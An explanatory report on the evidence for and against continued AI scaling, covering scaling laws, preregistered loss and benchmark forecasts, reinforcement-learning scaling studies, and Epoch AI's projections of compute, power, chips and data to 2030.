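# Forecasts and benchmarks as public evidence on whether AI models can keep scaling

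## What it means for scaling to continue, and why outsiders find it hard to check

Scaling means improving artificial intelligence (AI) models by keeping the same basic method but using more computing power, more data, more training, or more computation for each answer. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next word and that run products such as ChatGPT. Before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers looked for progress in new network designs, called architectures. Then researchers found scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size or to the compute or data used to train it, and companies came to expect that a bigger budget would buy a better model. Wei illustrated the resulting progress in *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a set of slides from his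 time as a research scientist at OpenAI, by noting that a model could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019 but could write an essay about almost anything by 2024.

AI companies, investors and critics make confident, opposing claims about whether scaling will continue. Almost nobody who hears these claims can look inside a model to see who is right.

### Three ways to spend more

The oldest form of scaling is the larger training run. Engineers train a bigger network on more text and measure the work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes. *Scaling*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, sorted models into generations by this measure. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first of the second generation. A third-generation model takes between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and costs a billion dollars or more, and a fourth-generation model might cost over $10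 billion.

After that first training, a company can also use more compute for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem and writes out its intermediate steps (its "chain of thought"), a program or a person judges the answer, and training makes the steps that led to good answers more likely. Compute grows with the number of problems and attempts. Wei treats this kind of reinforcement learning as a second paradigm of scaling, alongside next-word prediction.

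The remaining form is inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question or doing a task. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning, so companies tend to increase both together. Much of the public argument overlooks these other forms of scaling. People who say "scaling is over" often mean only that larger training runs have stopped improving models as much as they did, which doesn't show that the other forms have stopped working. According to Willison (2024), a software developer with a widely read blog, the new story that December was that model scaling was dead and "inference scaling" had taken its place.

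### Four claims inside one sentence

"Scaling will continue" combines four claims: the inputs will keep growing, the model's error will keep falling, useful abilities will follow, and the cost will stay affordable. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true, and people often cite evidence for one as if it settled another.

The inputs to scaling are chips, electricity, data and money. People have worried about data the longest. In *AI scaling myths* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers showed signs of having reached the limit of high-quality training text. If they were right, training runs on fresh text would have to stop growing even if every other part of the process still worked.

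A scaling law describes only a model's error in predicting text, and it holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) lists several. The data must contain an almost continuous supply of harder and rarer patterns, so that a larger model always has something left to learn. The architecture must be able to express those patterns, and training must stay stable as the model grows. Gary Marcus, an author and long-standing critic of the industry, argued in Fortune (2025) that scaling laws, unlike gravity, are observations that might stop holding, much as Moore's Law about computer chips held for decades and then arguably slowed.

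Even if models keep making fewer errors in predicting the next word, it remains unclear whether they will become more useful, since people don't buy them for that skill. Marcus argues that better word prediction is a long way from deep comprehension. *AI scaling myths* similarly argues that people read more into the predictability of scaling than the research supports. A newer doubt is how far the abilities models have gained on tests carry over to real work. In late 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared test-based trends with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and concluded that the trends greatly overstate the length of task a model can finish in real research work.

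OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* examines this claim for lay readers. If the formula is taken at face value, with logarithms to base ten, each unit increase in intelligence requires ten times the resources, and three require a thousand times the starting amount. Altman presents this as good news because the gains continue, but a critic could cite the same formula to object to the expense.

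CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, worked through an example with older models that wrote computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same curve, a billion dollars would reach only about 80%, and a trillion dollars 90%. But real pass rates had already overtaken the curve when CSET published it, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Such a curve shows what more money buys when the method stays the same. Better scores alone therefore can't establish that scaling works, since part of any gain may come from new methods at the same cost.

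Whether companies can afford to keep scaling also depends on their customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months before, while the company had committed to buy about $750 billion of computing through the end of the decade. This account is secondhand, from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost openly hostile to OpenAI, and the Journal's sources were unnamed, so it deserves some caution. Even if the figures are right, two months of flat sales are evidence about price and demand, not about whether the next, larger model will make fewer errors.

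Many people hear a fifth claim in the sentence, that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. This claim is much stronger, and one can accept the other four and reject it. In a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited in AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about reaching AGI, though critics sometimes cite the result as if the researchers had forecast an end to progress.

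### The dispute over a "wall"

For about a year and a half after GPT-4, the common view in the industry was that technical progress was "simply a matter of resources", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* Before GPT-5's release, One Useful Thing reported that few of the insiders its author had spoken to expected the benefits of scaling to end before the $10 billion generation of models.

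In late 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and perhaps the best-known champion of scaling, now said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Marcus, who had published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, felt vindicated. The essay had met a rough reception, including Altman's public reply, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Early in 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and many users found it disappointing. Later that year Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the AI policy newsletter Transformer that he believed OpenAI itself had thought GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a model from Anthropic. Even a specialist like him was guessing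 at what the company thought of its own product, and most outsiders could not get much closer.

*Is AI progress slowing down?*, published by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor on 18 December 2024, argues that industry leaders' forecasts deserve no special weight. Those leaders had confidently told the public that making models larger would keep improving them, and within weeks several were saying something different just as confidently. The essay argues that people who could be that wrong, or change their position that quickly, shouldn't be given extra credence. It also rejects the objection that insiders know the technology better, on the grounds that academia has as much AI expertise as industry does.

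One strength of the argument is that it doesn't depend on whether scaling had stalled. Its weakness is that good forecasters should change their minds when new results come in, so a reversal alone is weak evidence. Insiders also see results from unreleased models, which academics can't. But outsiders can't tell whether an insider is speaking from those results or from an interest in the outcome. That interest can encourage pessimism as well as optimism, so the leaders' new pessimism earned no more trust than their earlier optimism. TIME noted that Sutskever had just founded a company with less money and computing power than its rivals, and that a breakdown of scaling would conveniently reduce their advantage.

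### Where the argument stands at the end of 2026

On 10 November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years, published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but says it "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that new high-quality data are scarce, that computing for the largest models costs too much, and that the panel looks to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time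 to reason. It also quotes the panel as saying that "AI is not yet paying its way."

The phrase "running out of road" comes from the headline. The panel defined scaling as using ever more compute and data to build models, and it described the move to inference compute as leaving the scaling paradigm. Under the wider definition used here, that move would be a change from one form of scaling to another. The panel also did not forecast a slowdown. It wrote that if the present pace lasts, readers "should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much."

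Seven months earlier a different Stanford team had published the 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey that began as part of AI100 (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, 2026). Its chapter *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026) calls AI's advance "a story of wonder and speed". In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich headed his own annual review, *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), with the line "AI is building AI". Companies have an obvious reason to agree. When the Wall Street Journal asked about the flat revenue, an OpenAI spokesman said the company was still in "the very early stages of realizing the economic potential" of AI.

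These statements conflict less than the headlines do. AI100 warns about inputs and their price, the AI Index reports enthusiastically on measured abilities, and both could be right. The disagreement is over how long abilities can keep rising if inputs become scarcer and more expensive, and whether the measured abilities are the useful ones.

### What makes evidence usable from outside

To check whether scaling is continuing, outsiders need to know how much compute and data went into each model and how well the model performed. Companies publish less of this than they used to. Fudan University, summarising the 2026 AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts (the size of the network) or dataset sizes, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing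 the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with low marks for data sources and computing resources.

So outsiders have to rely on what others publish, which is far more useful when it states an expectation in advance, with a test clear enough that it could fail. Marcus told TIME of the wall he had predicted, "I didn't know exactly when it would happen". Without a date, that prediction can't be proved wrong, because the wall could always come later. The OpenAI spokesman's more optimistic "very early stages" also lacks a date by which it could be tested.

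Figures must also be defined the same way from one year to the next. In late September 2026, the circulating figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October it turned out to be about $50 billion, and the difference reportedly came from counting the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners. Comparing the two figures would have wrongly suggested that revenue had collapsed.

Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Fudan University and Help Net Security both relay the AI Index, so they count as one source. A second source would be another group that did its own measuring. A result is also more credible when outsiders can access the questions, data or method and try to refute it.

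The most common evidence of this kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real software problems, and a model scores when its repair passes the tests. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. At that point a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, and even a much better model would score only slightly higher.

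A high score may also reflect contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data. For example, a model might be tested on last year's olympiad after being trained on a website that published the solutions. Developers can get a milder version of the same effect without any leak by training for the style of a test. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how the best models first scored between 0 and 5% on two hard new benchmarks and passed 20% soon after. It interprets this rise as a sign that such tests had become training goals, and says the same rise on unseen tests would be much better news.

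A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test and sets its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. A model that can run its own code and try ten times will usually beat the same model with one try and no tools, so two published scores are comparable only if both tests used the same harness.

A forecaster's track record is all of their past predictions scored against what happened, and it serves the same purpose as a model's benchmark score. Benaich publishes predictions every year and later grades them, which few commentators on AI do. His announcement of the 2026 edition recalls three that came true, including one that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1. Readers can tell little about his accuracy from three correct predictions in nine years of reports unless they also count the misses.

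## Scaling laws and predictions made before training

A scaling law lets a developer make a numerical forecast of a model's error before training ends, then check it when the run is finished. The forecast is usually of error in predicting text, so it can be accurate without showing what the model will be able to do.

### How the formula works

The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. C is training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.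 A sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and choose the values of E, A and α that best fit the measurements.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left, so about 79% of the original reducible error remains. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute.

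The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because E does not change. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and 1.5 of that is irreducible, ten times the compute lowers the loss only to about 1.95. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token then rises from 13.5% to 14.3%. A change of that size might come with a large difference in what the model can do or with no noticeable difference, and we can't predict which from the formula.

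Taking logarithms turns the formula into log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, which is a straight line with slope −α on a chart with logarithmic axes. Each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the reducible error falls by the same percentage. If the price of compute stays the same, spending must grow by that factor too, which is the same trade-off as in Altman's formula. Plotted against dollars on a linear scale, the same measurements form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens.

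### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the clearest historical case of a developer predicting a large model's performance in advance. GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI used small models to predict how it would perform. The company trained a series of them with the same methods, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula above to the results. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI made a highly accurate prediction of the model's final loss on internal company code that was kept out of the training data.

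OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted a similar power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

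The GPT-4 Technical Report made no prediction for the 15 hardest HumanEval problems. If small models almost never solve a problem, there is no reliable pass rate to extrapolate from. This is a serious gap, because people who ask whether scaling will continue are often asking about tasks that today's models can't do.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had scored worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement. OpenAI also reported exam results without describing an advance forecast for them. For example, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

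Outsiders can't check much of this. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, and its charts show compute only relative to GPT-4's. It also didn't say where it had registered the predictions, so readers have to trust that it made them before it had the results.

### Predictions since GPT-4

In the same document, OpenAI said that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and that it hoped others would do the same. A reader can check whether a company has done this for a given model by looking in the model's technical report for the forecast, the date the company made it, and the compute used to train the smaller models it was based on.

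Marin, an open research project, has publicly registered predictions made before training. According to *About Delphi*, a model description on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI, Marin predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the training run. Marin also forecasts scores on HumanEval and two other benchmarks, but the 0.2% figure applies only to loss.

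In spring 2026 the project registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reposts an announcement by the computer scientist Percy Liang, reports that the run's loss was lower than forecast. A lower loss is better for the model, but strictly speaking the forecast missed, and judging it requires knowing by how much. Both of these Marin runs used about 10^23 FLOP, at least a thousand times less than the third-generation commercial models described earlier. They show that a developer can publish its forecasts before the results are in, but they don't test the formula at the scale that companies and critics argue about.

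A successful forecast shows that one training recipe behaved regularly between the smallest model in the fit and the largest model trained. It cannot show that the next forecast will succeed, because beyond that range the training data may run short or training may become unstable, and neither problem can be predicted from the small models.

Even if nothing of the kind happens, it is hard to tell from past runs where the floor, or irreducible loss, lies. Take two curves that both start at a loss of 2.0. The first has an irreducible loss of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.05, and the second has an irreducible loss of 1.7 and an exponent of about 0.09. Over the first hundredfold increase in compute they stay within 0.003 of each other, a smaller gap than the 0.2% margin of Marin's forecast, so someone with results from only that range could hardly choose between them. After another ten-thousandfold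 increase, the first has reached 1.75 and is still falling usefully, while the second is at 1.79 and can never go below 1.7.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction. It treats the regularity of scaling laws as a real predictive signal, and it also calls for independent groups to compare influential compute-based forecasts with what later happens. That seems the right way to treat measured regularities like these, which are worth using but need a new test each time their range is extended.

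### From lower error to better scores

Multiple-choice tests show clearly how a regular error can turn into an irregular score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of openly available models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks. Because the models varied in size and stage of training, the researchers could measure how closely the score on each question followed training compute. They repeated this measurement at every step of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a score.

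On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step in the calculation, comparing the correct answer with the other options, reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

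Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability, as the scaling law predicted, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong option changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for those too. Their results cover only multiple-choice questions, so they don't explain every irregular score, but they show that a score can change erratically while the underlying error falls smoothly.

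*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered too widely to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

A task where scores suddenly leap counts as unpredictable even though the models improved on it a great deal, so the 39% figure doesn't mean that scaling failed on the other 61%. The figure also describes individual tasks. The study that supplied the data had argued that averages over many tasks follow a clearer trend than single tasks do. Both findings can be true, since irregularities partly cancel in an average. But the average is little help in predicting whether a model will be able to do one particular job.

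More worryingly, scaling trends can depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied and found that three showed different trends in the two groups' experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores moved up and down with scale in one group's experiments and followed a clean scaling law in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text on which researchers measured loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a reading test. The paper acknowledges that all this evidence comes from two existing projects. The evidence describes current practice, and better methods might make more tasks predictable.

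Several groups have since claimed to have such methods. The most detailed case comes from Apple, where Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The usual approach has two steps: predict loss from compute, then predict the score from loss. Meta used it to forecast test scores for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Krajewski and colleagues instead fitted a single formula for accuracy Q,

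−log Q = A / C^α

which has the same shape as OpenAI's law for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests they first subtracted what a model would score by guessing. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs on twelve benchmarks and predicted the larger ones with an average error of about two percentage points. The best result was within about half a point, on a science test, and the worst was more than five points off, on a test of school mathematics.

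In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by more than four, apparently because errors in the first step grew in the second. On ARC Challenge, one two-step formula fit the smaller runs better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger runs less accurately. More generally, a curve that closely fits past results may predict later ones poorly.

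The predictions were good, but they did not extrapolate far. The largest test run used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated by a factor of a thousand. Krajewski and colleagues also left out results close to random guessing, and they found that the fits became fragile below a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. Models they trained only on a general collection of web text did no better than chance on code and mathematics. The study shows that many scores are predictable once a model has visibly begun to learn the task, provided the kind of data stays the same, so it doesn't really contradict Lourie and colleagues.

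*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), by researchers at New York University, replaces formulas with a neural network trained to continue a model's record of test scores, using that record and the model's losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, and the method also worked on model families absent from its training data. The forecasts are more accurate, but nobody can check them by hand. They also require test scores from earlier in training, so they can't be made for a model whose training hasn't started.

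There is evidence that lower loss goes with greater ability under the right conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 result in which models with the same loss had matching abilities despite differences in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. Companies, however, change their data from one model to the next. They also train models further after the initial run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can shift test scores substantially without any change in the compute used for the first run. The paper also cites work showing that training on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable than they otherwise would.

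These predictions don't show whether users benefit. Even a perfect forecast of a model's HumanEval score would only tell us how well it writes short Python functions, while a company buying a coding assistant wants to know whether it can be trusted with a large program that somebody else wrote.

### Whether reinforcement learning scales in the same way

Until 2025 researchers had no comparable laws for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) looking for one, mostly at Meta. They proposed an S-shaped curve for the share of problems that a model solves:

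R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is now the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2, a model reaches 40% at C_mid. Doubling the compute brings it to 52%, and doubling again brings it to about 58%. The loss formula also has a limit, but progress towards the pass-rate ceiling can slow within a few doublings.

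The main experiment trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems, measured how many the model solved as training went on, and fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours. The curve closely predicted the result at 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extend a run already under way to two or three times the GPU-hours used for the fit, which is easier than predicting a new model's performance from models a thousand times smaller. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The model improved on a separate mathematics competition too, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well such gains carry over to other work.

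The ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. A flattening curve is therefore evidence that one recipe is near its limit, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning as a whole.

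Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in the November 2025 preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the returns are nevertheless poor. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord found a similar slope in a later chart, where a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised the scores of OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88%.

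Ord argues that reasoning models improved quickly despite these poor returns because reinforcement learning started out using very little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as the initial training run, making it ten times larger adds only about 9% to the total. Consistent with this, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on the initial training. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought that the leading companies were close to this point. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the gains that required little extra compute ended, with further progress depending mainly on inference compute.

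The arithmetic about cost is sound and doesn't depend on the exact slope, but the evidence for the slope is weaker. Ord read it from one company's charts, mostly for one kind of mathematics test, and he had to infer how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5. He then multiplied this slope by older estimates of how inference compares with training to estimate that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which he calls an educated guess. Comparing the two forms of scaling also slightly understates the value of reinforcement learning because, as Ord points out, it taught the models to make use of longer reasoning.

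The best available answer comes from experiments by Khatri and colleagues, although they appeared a month earlier and weren't written as a reply. If changes to the training recipe can raise both the performance ceiling and the speed of learning, then the slope on OpenAI's charts reflects the methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods could achieve the same gain with less compute. But the experiments don't show that methods will improve fast enough to offset a tenfold increase in compute at each step. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how much compute each new model used for reinforcement learning, and the companies keep most of those figures confidential.

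## Projections of computing power, electricity, data and money

Input projections estimate whether anyone can obtain the compute that a larger model needs, which scaling laws don't show. Outsiders can investigate this fairly well because data centres, power stations and chip factories are large, slow to build and hard to hide. A projection extends the recent growth of training compute to a future year and compares the result with the chips, electricity, data and money that will probably be available by then. If supplies fall short, training runs will have to grow more slowly. Sufficient supplies mean that the larger run is feasible and affordable, but the resulting model could still be disappointing.

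### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla et al. (2024) assumed that training compute would keep growing fourfold each year. The largest runs by mid-2024 had used about 5×10^25 FLOP. Six more years of growth would multiply this by 4^6, or about 4,100, giving 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, released in 2019. They then estimated the largest run that each constraint, taken separately, would allow.

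| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Communication delay | (a limit on speed) | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

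The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most developers wanted in 2024, and analysts use it as a unit for comparing quantities of different chips.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* bases its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, requiring 27 megawatts of capacity. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expects chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a less precise number format to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 GW, compared with about 1 GW for a large aluminium smelter.

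To see whether one company could get that much power, Epoch AI began with about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15% a year would bring it to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The leading company might control a third of this and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. The result is sensitive to the growth rates because the 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 12% a year instead of 15%, only about 20 GW would remain for AI.

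The projected run needs chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI thought the main difficulties would be high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. It expected chipmakers to overcome them in time.

The data limit follows from two rules of thumb. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters N multiplied by the number of training tokens D, and an efficient run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

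C = 6·N·D = 6·(D/20)·D = 0.3·D²

so doubling the data allows four times the compute. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, which allows roughly 7.5×10^28 FLOP. A run of 2×10^29 needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI filled the gap mainly with images and video, counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens, though it considered anything from 2 to 290 defensible. This is why the range for data is so wide.

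The remaining limit is the time signals take to travel between chips. A model must finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next, so a large enough training run would take too long no matter how many chips it used.

Epoch AI chose low, middle and high values for each input, using the available evidence and its own intuitions, and combined them in a simulation to produce the ranges. It concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP was probably feasible and that power would probably be the first constraint to limit growth. Its low estimates for power and data are both below 2×10^29 FLOP, so by its own figures the trend could end before 2030.

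### The second projection

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, updated the work in September 2025. Epoch AI said the conclusions were its own. DeepMind has an obvious stake in them, but readers can at least redo most of the arithmetic.

In the new projection, training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, and the largest run of 2030 uses about 10^29 FLOP. That is half the earlier figure and, by the projection's estimate, 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The projection relies on synthetic data (training material generated by models), which the 2024 projection deliberately left out. Investment is its largest uncertainty. According to the short version, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, power is unlikely to limit training before 2028, and the problem looks solvable after that with solar panels, batteries, off-grid gas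 turbines, and runs spread over several sites.

The 2024 calculation assumed that training runs would become three times longer, but by 2025 reports suggested that they had settled at around two months. If runs do not get longer but the other two savings hold, a 10^29 run would need about 8 GW instead of 3. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on past growth in large AI computers, that the leading one in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

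A further difficulty, mentioned only in a footnote, is that training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year while the world's installed stock of AI chips was growing only 2.3-fold. Epoch AI answered that one frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the stock, which left plenty of room. That is true for a while, but if runs stay the same length and grow fourfold a year, a single run would occupy about 40% of the stock by 2030, and at fivefold growth it would need more than all of it. In 2024 Epoch AI had judged that one run could use between 16% and 40%. So the trend might just last until 2030, but it could hardly continue much longer unless chip production sped up.

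Epoch AI has also published an argument against its own forecast. According to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10 billion to $30 billion site takes two to three. Each step up in scale therefore requires a company to commit money earlier, with less evidence that the investment will pay off.

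### What companies had built by late 2026

Construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's list of planned sites shows Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million in January 2028, which implies a doubling about every eight months. At either rate, one site would reach the 2024 projection of 20 million H100-equivalents during 2029. Plans can slip, but the plan for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, seems to have held. Epoch AI had expected it to take the record in July, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes it as the world's largest in November.

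The evidence behind these figures is unusually open. Epoch AI maps sites using satellite images and building permits. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 sites it followed in late 2025 held about 15% of global AI compute. By September 2026, its map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, though the estimate is still partly guesswork.

The 2024 projection gave a range of 1 to 5 GW of power for a single site in 2030. By spring 2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, was already within that range, with a capacity of about 1.1 GW. It had cost about $35 billion. The highest power capacity at any single site has doubled roughly every ten months since mid-2024.

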